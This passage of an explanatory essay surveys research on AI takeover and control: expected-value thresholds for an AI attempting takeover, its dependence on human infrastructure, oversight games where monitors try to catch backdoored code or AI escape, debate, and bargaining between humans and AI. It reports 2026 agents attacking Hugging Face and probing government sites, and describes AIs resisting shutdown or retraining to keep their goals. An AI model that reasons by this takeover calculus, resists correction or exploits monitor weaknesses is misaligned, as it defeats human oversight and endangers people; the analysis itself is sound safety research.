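According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for AI risk assumes that takeover would be easy. If an AI is almost certain to succeed, the consequences of failure hardly matter. If it has many ways to gain power, a rule against lying or killing may only lead it to choose one that the rule doesn't cover. Even an AI with a very modest goal might then take over. Bostrom's example is a machine that has to make at least one paperclip and seizes the world's resources to keep checking that it has done so.

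The calculation changes once takeover is difficult. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and continued cooperation with people at 60. If *p* is its chance of success, an attempt is worth 100*p* on average. This beats cooperation only when *p* is above 60%. More generally, if *S*, *F* and *C* are the values of success, failure and cooperation, an attempt pays when

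*p* > (*C* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

Treating the AI better raises *C*. If cooperation is worth 80, the AI needs an 80% chance of success. If it expects people to delete it soon, cooperation may be worth only 20, and a 20% chance is enough.

Detection, by contrast, reduces the chance of success. If people stop a share *d* of all attempts before they can work, the plan has to succeed more often in the remaining cases to make up for this, so the AI divides the threshold by (1 − *d*).

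| Situation | Value of cooperation | Value of failure | Attempts that people stop early | Chance of success needed if not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 0 | 0% | 60% |
| Better treatment | 80 | 0 | 0% | 80% |
| Deletion expected soon | 20 | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| Failure is worse | 60 | −50 | 0% | 73% |
| Some detection | 60 | 0 | 20% | 75% |
| Good detection | 60 | 0 | 40% | 100% |
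| Better treatment and some detection | 80 | 0 | 20% | 100% |

In the last two rows, even a perfect plan would leave the AI no better off than not trying. People can reach that point with fairly modest detection if they also treat the AI well. Inhibitions also help. If the AI's dislike of the deceit involved lowers the value of an attempt by 10 points, the starting threshold rises from 60% to 70%.

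However, the result depends heavily on the AI's ambition. If it valued success at a million and cooperation still at 60, a 0.006% chance of success would be enough to justify an attempt. Bales had this kind of goal in mind when he wrote about scope. Kind treatment and good detection would do little to deter a system with such a goal, or one that was badly overconfident. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones in a model.

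*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* also applies to smaller bids for power, such as avoiding shutdown or obtaining more computing power. These may be easier, and failure may have milder consequences, so an AI could find them worthwhile long before it found a takeover worthwhile. Carlsmith grants a common objection, that people will eventually build systems that could take over easily, may be right. But he thinks weaker systems matter too, because people could use their work to prepare. A limited superintelligence would be one of these weaker systems as long as its limits held. People might also be able to offer it a deal that made cooperation the better choice.

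### Power stations, chips and repairs

Even a successful takeover could destroy the AI. If it killed everyone tomorrow, it would soon shut down. Cortés's men could eat Mexican maize, but an AI needs electricity from a grid that people run. AI Impacts points out that it also needs replacement parts and a chip industry with suppliers all over the world. The chips last about five to seven years. At an average of six years, a data centre the size of Colossus 2 would lose about 200 of them every day.

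An AI's independence is the share of its output that it could produce without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. Today that share is close to zero over any long period. A small system might last longer than a large one, because it could run on a few chips and some solar panels while a robot or two salvaged spare parts from abandoned data centres. But a superintelligence might need far more hardware, and salvaged parts would run out unless it learned to make new ones.

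An AI that depended on people would have a reason to keep them alive, but not to leave them in charge. Dictators depend on farmers and engineers but still rule them. An AI that controlled the money or the weapons could force people to keep the power stations running. People could strike or sabotage the machines, as they have under human rulers, and the AI would know that it could not survive without people. This is the Goldilocks zone that Bales described.

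Robots could remove that need. Ajeya Cotra of METR uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for a population of AI systems that could keep growing if all humans died. In the Asterisk interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she says this would require mines, factories, chip plants and robots to operate all of them without human labour. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she considers it plausible within five to ten years. She was writing about AI that could draw on the whole economy's resources, so a system confined to one data centre would first have to get control of that economy.

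Building a robot economy in secret would be very hard. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* predicts that robots would build more robots, and names chip factories as the main difficulty. Its rough guess is that this might take about a year, and it predicts a result comparable in size to the entire world economy. Even if it were built underground, as the essay suggests, an economy that large would need ore, energy and transport that people would notice. A year also seems very fast, since people usually need several years to build a single chip plant.

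An AI would find it much easier to let people build the robots. Companies want them because they are useful, and armies want to keep up with other armies that have them. Ajeya Cotra describes a stage well beyond self-sufficiency, at which every country relies entirely on an automated military and AI systems could take over trivially if they wanted to. By then, people would have removed the physical limits that once held a superintelligence back.

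## Could people supervise and correct a system more capable than themselves?

People are more willing to give AI systems control of robots and weapons if they believe they could correct the systems later. Anthony Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that nobody could correct a superintelligence built the way companies build AI today. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled superintelligence. The institute's *FLI Newsletter November 2025* presents his paper as correcting the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain unprecedented wealth and power.

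### What control would consist of

Aguirre counts a system as under "meaningful human control" only if it has five properties. For an AI that runs a country's electricity grid, they might look like this:

- Comprehensibility. Engineers can find out why it cut power to a district.
- Goal modification. They can make it put hospitals ahead of factories.
- Behavioural boundaries. They can forbid it to touch the supply that cools nuclear plants, and the ban holds.
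- Decision override. They can restore power to a district it has cut off.
- Emergency shutdown. They can turn it off and run the grid by hand.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. A person can unplug a machine without understanding it, and an engineer may understand why a system is misbehaving but be unable to stop it.

Aguirre gives three arguments that people could not keep control of a superintelligence. First, trying to control it would put people in conflict with something faster and more strategic than they are, so the constraints they started with would fail. Second, even a perfectly aligned system would think too fast and too deeply for human control to be meaningful. Third, companies racing each other have strong reasons to delegate more to AI and check its work less.

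He illustrates the second argument with a chief executive whose company works 50 times faster than she does. While she sleeps for eight hours, her staff get through 400 hours of work, or ten working weeks. As Clark (2025) explains in *Import AI 435*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, the staff mean well but can't wait weeks for every answer, so they find ways to make decisions without her. Clark finds the analogy "quite persuasive".

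### Which of these arguments apply to a limited system?

The analogy depends on how fast the AI runs. The earlier estimates for copies of a 2026 model in one data centre ranged from one-eighth to four times human speed. At four times human speed, the company would do 32 hours of work during the executive's eight-hour night, which is less than one working week. People could supervise a single AI at that speed much as they supervise a busy colleague.

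A large number of copies would bring the problem back. A copy that writes 35 tokens a second produces about 1,600 words a minute. Most adults read about 250 words a minute, so six people reading without a break couldn't keep up with one copy. Reading everything from the 1.8 million copies in the low estimate would take more than 11 million people. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly concludes that the speed, expertise and attention of human operators naturally limit which systems anyone could control.

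Starting constraints can matter a great deal, as titotal's games with an extra queen showed, so Aguirre's claim that people would lose regardless of the initial constraints is too strong. A system without physical reach is also much easier to shut down than one that runs the power stations. But Aguirre's argument about competition still applies. A company that keeps its AI slow and isolated may lose customers to one that doesn't, so the limits may not last.

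Limiting a system's scale helps least with making it comprehensible. One slow copy in a sealed room could still have ideas that no human can follow. Restricting what kind of system people build might help more. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) describes the dangerous combination as high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A system that lacks one of these might be brilliant in only one field, or unable to act without constant human direction. Even *Control Inversion* allows that people might in theory keep control of a superintelligence by building it from parts with mathematically proven behavior and expanding its abilities gradually. Aguirre thinks this would require reversing nearly everything about how companies now work.

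*Reframing AI Loss of Control* sets a different standard. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and names four things this takes:

- People can choose their goals and change them.
- They have a working "control loop", in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene.
- They have enough different responses, and enough time and force, to deal with whatever gets in the way.
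- The parts of the system they rely on pull in compatible directions.

Suppose an AI runs a town's waterworks in a way that nobody understands. By Aguirre's standard, the town has already lost part of its control. But people still control whether they have clean water if they can test their tap water with their own kits and switch to a reservoir if the tests show a problem. Keeping this kind of control is more achievable than understanding a superintelligence. However, it works only for goals that people can measure for themselves, and only while they keep the reservoir.

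The same definition also makes control easier to lose because it includes accidents. An AI could disrupt the water supply without seeking or gaining control of anything, and the town would still lose control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* concludes that this can happen with AI far below superintelligence.

### Authority that nobody can follow

Governments have long supervised people who know more than they do. Legislators oversee central banks, for example, even if they couldn't set an interest rate themselves. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that such arrangements work only because both sides have roughly comparable minds. Theories of government leave this assumption unstated, he says, because it has always been true.

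To see what happens when it is false, Rost imagines an AI authority with a restricted mandate. The AI is far better at governing than any human institution, but a constitution confines it to one task, such as checking whether countries obey a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job.

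He applies six tests and illustrates each with a different institution. He uses central banks only for accountability, but they are a useful comparison for all six.

| Test | A central bank | The AI authority | Rost's verdict on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | People can follow an argument about interest rates | Its reasoning may be beyond any human mind | Fails, and needs new theory |
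| Accountability: does it have to explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | It publishes minutes and testifies to legislators, and politicians can replace its leaders | Overseers can't judge its explanations, and there is no official to replace | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility: can people correct it or close it down? | Legislators can change its mandate | It would have to accept limits it could overcome | Depends on technical progress |
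| Non-domination: can people contest its power? | Legislators and courts can overrule it | It could interfere in people's lives at will | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity: does it do only what lower levels of government can't? | It leaves taxes and schools to elected governments | It does nearly everything better, so its mandate tends to grow | Fails, but better design might repair it |
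| Resilience: can society cope if it breaks down? | The treasury and other regulators can step in | Everything depends on one system | Fails, but better design might repair it |

The failures on the last two tests have familiar fixes. Independent courts could enforce the limits of the AI's mandate, and several AI systems could check one another so that no single failure is fatal. Rost doesn't think redesign can fix the other two failures, because nobody has worked out what it would mean to justify a decision to people who can't follow the reasons, or for people to contest the power of a system that outperforms them at everything.

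On legitimacy, he distinguishes a decision whose reasons are hidden from one whose reasons nobody could understand. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes. Its developer had kept the method secret, though it was a simple statistical model that later research found no more accurate than untrained volunteers. The court allowed judges to use the scores if they were warned about the program's limits and didn't let the scores determine the sentence. Disclosing the method would have solved the secrecy problem, but disclosure wouldn't help people who can see all of a superintelligence's reasoning and still not follow it.

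A limited system might be easier to correct than Rost expects. He rejects the idea of keeping an AI correctable by making sure that it lacks the means to resist, because this contradicts his assumption that the AI is more capable than everyone. But a system can be better than people at analysing treaties, and advise them on that subject, without having access to locked doors or power switches. Physical limits could therefore keep the AI correctable, provided that its advice doesn't persuade people to remove them.

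### Why the checks would fail together

A central bank's overseers don't need every check to work. The bank may explain itself badly, but it still has to testify, and if the testimony is poor, politicians can replace the governor. If three independent checks each miss one serious mistake in five, only one in 125 gets past all three.

Rost argues that people must be able to evaluate an authority for themselves to meet three of his tests, which are accepting its reasons, judging its performance and contesting its decisions. If an AI is beyond their understanding, they lose all three checks at once. Mistakes that get past one check then tend to get past the others, and in the worst case three checks together miss one mistake in five, the same share as one check alone. A fourth check with the same blind spot wouldn't help. Measuring results instead of reasons avoids some of this problem, but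 Rost points out that the AI may understand better than anyone whether the measure captures what people care about, and may be able to influence the measure.

One objection is that Rost took his tests from theories of democracy, so an AI ruler was bound to fail. He replies that the tests aren't rigged because they give mixed results for existing institutions, but this answers only part of the objection. He calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the checks to work, so under a radical gap the checks fail almost by definition. He explains what people would lose beyond that point, but people can't use his argument to determine whether a particular AI has reached it.

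### When checking is easier than doing

The best reason for optimism is that people can often check an answer they could never have found. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes a single multiplication. The proofs that models wrote in Lean are also easier to check than to find. In such cases, an AI would keep much of its advantage even if it had to reason in ways that people can follow, because the difficulty lies in finding the answer. This counts against Rost's view that an AI would lose its advantage under that requirement.

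Checking is harder when it means confirming that something has no flaws. A reviewer approving a million lines of code has to be right about every line, because one hidden fault can cause harm. Some plans also can't be checked until their effects appear, which may take decades.

People supervise experts in fields they don't understand. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique, but she can ask how many of his patients recovered, get a second opinion and sue him if he was negligent. All three methods rely on other experts who are about as able as the surgeon and don't share his interests. Similarly, legislators use staff economists to help judge a central bank. No human could play that role for a superintelligence, so people would need help from AI they trust.

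Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings, but no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. It also reports no known work on how humans could review the huge volumes of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce. Researchers in a related field, AI control, design safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to subvert them. Developers have begun applying these safeguards to AI agents at work, but nobody has yet demonstrated a full argument that they would make a powerful, possibly misaligned system safe to deploy.

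### How debate is meant to help a weaker judge

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the judge as assessing the arguments instead of the underlying task.

Suppose two AIs disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The judge asks each for its value at the halfway point. If the values match, the disagreement arises in the second half; if they differ, it arises in the first. The judge keeps halving the disputed part, and after 20 rounds only one step remains, which she can check by hand. This lets her catch an AI that lies about a calculation far too long for her to work through, as long as its opponent is honest and competent.

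Most important questions can't be divided this easily. If two advisers disagree about whether a treaty will prevent a war, they have no halfway value to compare. Debaters may also find some false claims easier to defend than the truth, or cooperate to fool the judge. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical, with little testing at scale.

### Four oversight games

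In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how oversight depends on the gap in ability. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent. They measured general ability with Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. They rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent, and fitted lines to show how each skill rises with general ability.

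The table gives their estimates for an opponent 400 points above the overseer. At that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Overseer's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them | Helps both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge chooses between two debaters | Helps judges but not debaters | 51.7% |
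| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for a fault hidden in a program | Helps both sides, opponents more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Helps monitors but not the AI | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap widens. Debate had the highest success rate at this gap, but its judge did barely better than chance, since a coin toss would be right half the time.

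The reasons for failure differ between games. In Backdoor Code, the stronger opponents were more likely to write a faulty program that worked at all, but they weren't better at hiding faults, so the steep rise in their success is weak evidence about deception. In Wargames, greater ability didn't help the escaping AI, and the low success rate implies that weaker monitors were at a large disadvantage from the start. That result also depends on the judgement of one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped.

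Engels and colleagues also tested a game that, like tic-tac-toe, rewards ability only up to a point. Two players take turns counting up from 1, each saying the next one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who goes first and stops at 1, 6, 11 and 16 always wins, however capable the opponent is. Oversight would be safest if people could find tasks like this, where the weaker side can play perfectly. Lean's proof-checking comes close, though someone still has to confirm that the theorem it checked is the one they wanted.

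### Supervising in steps

The success rates in the table already reflect the best use of nested oversight. In this method, people use a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, and once they trust the stronger model, they use it to oversee the next. Smaller gaps between models make each step easier, but the method works only if every step succeeds.

Suppose the target is 800 points stronger than the model people trust, and that overseers have a 400-point advantage against an opponent of equal general ability. This advantage works like a piece handicap in chess. With *n* steps of equal size, and assuming that general ability helps both roles equally, the formula of Engels and colleagues becomes

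chance of overall success = [1 / (1 + 10^((800/*n* − 400)/400))]^*n*

| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed | Chance that all succeed if overseers have no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% | 0.03% |

When the overseer has the advantage, supervising in four steps is almost four times as likely to succeed as supervising in one, though it still fails two times out of three. Extra steps lower the chance of success if the overseer lacks that advantage, so designing tasks that favour the overseer matters more than adding layers of supervision.

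Engels and colleagues extend the calculation to repeated risks. If each new generation of AI has a chance *p* of escaping control for good, and a new generation arrives every *τ* years, the chance that people are still in control after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*). With *p* at 10% and a new generation every three months, that chance falls to half in about 20 months. With one generation a year, it takes six and a half years. If *p* were 1%, it would take about 17 years even with a new generation every three months. For comparison, US regulators want the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to stay below one in 10,000 a year.

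These numbers are a reason for caution, but they aren't forecasts for superintelligence. The models dated from early 2025 and deceived only because they were instructed to, and each experiment covered a single step. The formula also assumes the steps are independent, but a flaw in one trusted model could carry over to every model it helps to check.

In later, related work, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents its safeguard for AI agents in use as a complement to the results of Engels and colleagues. *ReplayRCA* (2026) gives more direct evidence about weaker overseers, and suggests that they can make up for some lack of ability by reasoning longer. It tested AI supervisors that watched other AI agents work and could interrupt them when they seemed to be failing. One of the two supervisors that tied for the lead, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, is a small model that anyone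 can download. These two also did the most reasoning at each check, about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens, compared with about 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol at its highest setting.

The same supervisors were less reliable with the strongest worker. They raised false alarms in 18% of the cases where it was succeeding, compared with 8% for successful weaker workers. The strongest worker never failed in the test, so there was no way to tell how well they would have caught its mistakes. The test also measured only how well supervisors spot failure, and an agent that wanted to fool its supervisor would be harder to catch.

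### What the 2026 pauses show

Emergency shutdown is the property that depends least on understanding the system, and OpenAI used something like it twice in 2026. In August, the company said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company had stopped training its latest models again. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

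So developers of the most capable systems could still halt them, and were willing to do so at some cost in a competitive market. If a new generation of AI brings a new risk, each pause also gives people more time before the next generation. However, OpenAI stopped after the agents had misbehaved. The Associated Press linked the September pause to incidents during the summer, so the ability to stop the systems hadn't prevented the harm. OpenAI also reserved the decision to resume for itself, and released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later.

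These systems were running on the company's own servers, and people knew something was wrong. A superintelligence confined to one data centre would be just as easy to switch off, as long as it had no copies elsewhere and people weren't too dependent on it to do so. Knowing when to switch it off would be harder. The agents of 2026 left evidence that investigators could read, but a system that waited for the right moment, as Karnofsky described, would leave almost none until it acted, so its developers would have to be willing to stop it on suspicion alone.

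## When would a stronger AI choose agreement over conflict, and would humans gain from it?

An AI that expects its developers to switch it off on suspicion has a reason to resist first. But resistance is risky for the AI and harmful to everyone, so both sides might prefer a deal, just as governments with conflicting aims settle most of their disputes without fighting.

### Why wars happen although both sides lose

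In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained war as a failure of bargaining. Suppose two sides, A and B, want to divide resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes whatever the war doesn't destroy. If A wins with probability *p* and war destroys a share *d*, A expects *p*(1 − *d*) and B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Together they expect only 1 − *d*, while a peaceful split leaves them the full 1. If the odds are even and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each side expects 0.4 from fighting. Any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is then better for both than war.

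In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI systems with roughly human abilities. On this account, bargaining fails mainly because of hidden information or because nobody can enforce the promises a deal requires.

Hidden information matters because the two sides may disagree about who would win. If A puts its chance of winning at 80% and B puts its own at 50%, A wants at least 0.64 of what is at stake and B wants at least 0.4, which together exceed the whole. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common between people and AI. Nobody knows how to turn a test score into a chance of victory, and there has never been a war of this kind. Both sides also have a reason to bluff. And people who regard AI as just a tool may not think there is anyone to bargain with, which amounts to putting their own chance of victory at 100%.

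### A deal that cannot hold

Two sides that agree about each side's odds of winning can still go to war if one of them is growing stronger. Suppose people and an AI have resources worth 1 to divide this decade and another 1 in the next. If they fight now, the AI has a 30% chance of winning, and the winner takes everything in both decades. If they wait, the AI's chance rises to 95%. Each side loses 0.1, once, if they fight a war.

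| | Value to humans | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 | 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Peace on the best terms humans could get | 1 + 0.15 = 1.15 | 0 + 0.85 = 0.85 |
| A binding deal giving humans 70% in each decade | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |

Humans would get at most 0.15 in the second decade, because by then a war would be worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 to the AI and it would accept nothing less. Even if the AI gave up everything in the first decade, peace would be worth less to humans than attacking at once.

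The binding deal would be better than war for both sides. But once the AI was strong, it could demand 0.85 instead of the 0.3 it had agreed to. People can foresee this, so no deal holds unless the AI can bind itself in advance.

The result depends on how far the balance shifts. If the AI's later chance of winning stopped at 80%, peace could be worth up to 1.3 to humans, and they would no longer gain by attacking. They would also have no reason to attack if they had waited until the AI's chance of winning was already 40%. An attack would then be worth 1.1 to them, and peace could be worth as much even if the AI were certain to win later. So humans would be most tempted to attack while the AI is weak and they expect it to become strong soon, as with a limited superintelligence whose limits are about to disappear.

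Goldstein's historical examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. He expects AI to gain power faster than states do, because models improve with more computing and data, sometimes in sudden jumps, and can help improve their successors. In later work, Fearon argued that rational rivals may be able to avoid conflict by bargaining when power shifts gradually, so sudden jumps are probably the most dangerous. Goldstein therefore suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities.

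Some disputes are hard to settle because the settlement itself shifts power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later dispute. People who let an AI improve itself, even a little, weaken their own position in the same way.

Goldstein also worries that a war with AI would be hard to limit. Armies sometimes spare each other's cities because each side has cities to lose. An AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities. He suggests deliberately creating symmetry between the two sides, for example by giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica. That would give both sides a border to respect, but it would also give the AI the safe headquarters that Karnofsky thinks a rebellion would need.

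### Would legal rights for AI keep the peace?

The law can change what each side expects from the other. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law makes conflict more likely by treating an AI as the property of the company that made it. A company whose AI shares only some of its goals will want to retrain it or replace it with one that shares more. Either would stop the AI from achieving its own goals, so the AI has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people a stronger reason to shut it down.

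Salib and Goldstein describe the choice humans and AI face between attacking each other and keeping the peace as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects people to switch it off. A legal right to stay switched on wouldn't help much either, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI improved, and whatever the AI gained from it, people would lose.

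They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. Courts could then enforce ordinary bargains, such as a cancer treatment in exchange for computing time. They could not enforce a promise between humans and AI not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Each ordinary trade benefits both sides, and both would lose all future trades if they went to war.

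An example with invented numbers shows how trade changes the dilemma. Suppose each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and leaves the victim with 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade adds 5 to each side's payoff from mutual peace, a side facing a peaceful opponent gets 8 by staying peaceful and only 4 by attacking. But attacking remains the better response to an attack. Trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each side has to trust the other not to strike first.

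The proposal applies to AI of moderate power, which Salib and Goldstein define broadly as roughly human-level. They exclude systems that could reliably overpower humanity, because such systems might not need anything from people or risk anything by attacking them. They don't exclude every superintelligence, since people might remain useful to AI long after it surpassed them.

A superintelligence that relied on people to run its power stations would be a plausible trading partner. But a right to own property would let it buy more hardware and, eventually, robots. Even if each purchase were a fair trade, together they could cause the shift in power that makes deals collapse.

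In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept that people could make a mutually beneficial deal with a self-preserving AI that is too weak to take over, but they think the deal would probably last only until the AI could win. They reason that agreements between people depend on a balance of power in which neither side is sure of victory. A predator needs its prey in order to survive, whereas an invasive species can displace a native one and still thrive. Bengio and colleagues think AI is more like the invasive species, because companies are building it to do what humans do.

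The argument applies best to an AI that wants security above all. If an AI cared about people or expected other AI systems to punish it for breaking a bargain, it might keep one that it had the power to break. A balance of power also doesn't guarantee good terms, because a weaker party may accept a very bad deal to avoid a fight.

### Better than war, but worse than before

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) argues that humans could accept a deal with AI and still be worse off than they were before AI. Similarly, a shopkeeper might give a gang half her profits for protection because the alternative is losing the shop, even though she was better off before the gang arrived. Previous work mostly compared a deal with war, but Mohseni compares it with how well off people were before AI, which he calls the baseline. Bargaining guarantees people only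 their "disagreement point", which is what they would get if bargaining failed.

In his model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share *x*, and their payoff is

1 − e^(−*sx*)

where *s* measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have all the resources and *s* is 1, so their baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive, a fifth of them is enough to restore the baseline, because 5 × 0.2 is 1.

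The AI has its own goal, and its output towards that goal is its capability, *κ*, multiplied by its share of resources. It reaches full output only if humans receive enough to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise it produces only a fraction *θ* of that output, which is its independence. The AI's payoff is then

(1 − *α*) × its own output + *α* × the human payoff

where *α* is its alignment. At 0 it cares only about its own goal, and at 1 it cares only about people. If bargaining fails, humans lose part of their baseline, either in a fight or because the AI outcompetes them for land, energy and materials.

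An AI that doesn't care about people will give them only what their cooperation is worth to it. With all the resources and no human help, it would produce *κθ*. If it gives humans a share *x* of the resources in return for their help, it produces *κ*(1 − *x*). It therefore gains from cooperating only if *x* is below 1 − *θ*. The table assumes that sustaining human labour takes a twentieth of all resources.

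| Independence of the AI | Most it would leave to humans | Human payoff at that share, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 145% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 123% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 62% |

Exchange can therefore leave both sides better off only while independence is below 0.8. The same limit applies whenever sustaining human labour takes no more than a fifth of resources. The AI's capability doesn't change this limit, because it multiplies the AI's output equally with and without human help. This is encouraging, because a limited superintelligence, however capable, would have a selfish reason to share with people as long as it depended on them enough. Mohseni assumes that independence will rise with capability, but a system without robots might stay dependent for a long time.

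Humans may not get a good deal even when one is possible. If a breakdown in bargaining would leave them with half their baseline, a payoff of 0.32, they gain by accepting anything higher, and a share of only about 8% is enough for that. An AI with overwhelming bargaining power would offer hardly more. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A mutually beneficial exchange was possible in 62% of them, but an AI with no concern for people agreed to one in only 37%. These percentages reflect the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

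### What replaces dependence

People have leverage over an AI if they can withhold something it needs or harm it if bargaining fails. Once the AI is fully independent, they have only the threat of harm. In the example, people would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of the AI's potential output to secure a share that restores their baseline. Being able to destroy 5 units would be enough against an AI with a capability of 10, because that is half its output, but not against one with a capability of 100, because that is only a twentieth.

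Without leverage, people have to rely on alignment. Leaving humans a fifth of resources costs the AI 0.2*κ* of its own output and gives humans a payoff of 0.63. The AI benefits from this only if it cares enough about people, so alignment has to be greater than

0.2*κ* / (0.2*κ* + 0.63)

This minimum holds however the two sides bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the requirement is slightly higher.

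| AI capability | Minimum alignment under any form of bargaining | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

Nobody can measure a real system's alignment on this scale, and the numbers depend on the units chosen for each payoff. The upward trend holds for any choice of units, but it relies on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. He assumes that as the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from each extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value humans would get from the same unit.

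If that premise is false, the requirement stops rising, so nearly perfect alignment is necessary only for an AI that always wants more. When the AI's goal is worth no more to it at a capability of 1,000 than at 1, the two figures stay at 0.24 and 0.35. Similarly, in Mohseni's tests, the median requirement was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 without them when independence, bargaining power and the harm to humans from conflict were all high.

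Alignment also has to last as developers copy and modify AI systems. An AI that leaves people a fifth of its resources will grow more slowly than a selfish variant that keeps everything, unless penalties take more than a fifth of the variant's resources on average. If monitors catch 80% of selfish variants and take half their resources, the average loss is 40%, which is enough to remove their advantage. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, they catch fewer selfish variants as selfishness spreads. Once half the population was selfish, the selfish variants would take over. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside that population.

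### A selfish ruler with a reason for restraint

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about a superintelligence that does not value human welfare. He imagines one that needs zinc to make paperclips and can buy it from people or steal it. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by doing so than from the theft itself, the AI buys the zinc.

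Thompson then supposes that people lose their protections one at a time. If they can't punish the AI but can move to a rival AI's territory, the first AI takes less from them so that they stay. If they can't leave either, a sufficiently patient AI taxes them rather than taking everything, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce more zinc.

For example, an AI might gain 10 this year and 1 each later year by taking everything now, or gain 4 every year by collecting taxes. If it values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, taxing is worth 40 in total and taking everything is worth 19. If it values each year's income at only half of the previous year's, taking everything is worth 11 and taxing is worth 8. Taxing is worth more when the AI values each year's income at more than two-thirds of the previous year's.

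Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But a model whose developers replace it every few months may not expect to last long enough to collect future taxes. He also warns that training AI to care only about the short term could backfire. Such a system would have little reason to plan for gaining power over the long term, but if it already had power, it would have no reason to leave people anything.

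Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that gets only one chance to take from people. Unless the AI pays them in advance to produce more, they can choose to produce only what they consume, which leaves little to steal. This defense works only if people can refuse to work. Thompson concedes that the AI might enslave them, but argues that a patient owner would still keep its workers healthy and educated if that made them more productive.

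Thompson and Mohseni disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Thompson asks whether people escape total confiscation, while Mohseni asks whether they do at least as well as before AI. If an AI taxed people as heavily as it could without stopping their work, they would escape total confiscation but might still be worse off than before AI. Mohseni's model predicts a similar outcome when an AI has overwhelming bargaining power but still needs human labour.

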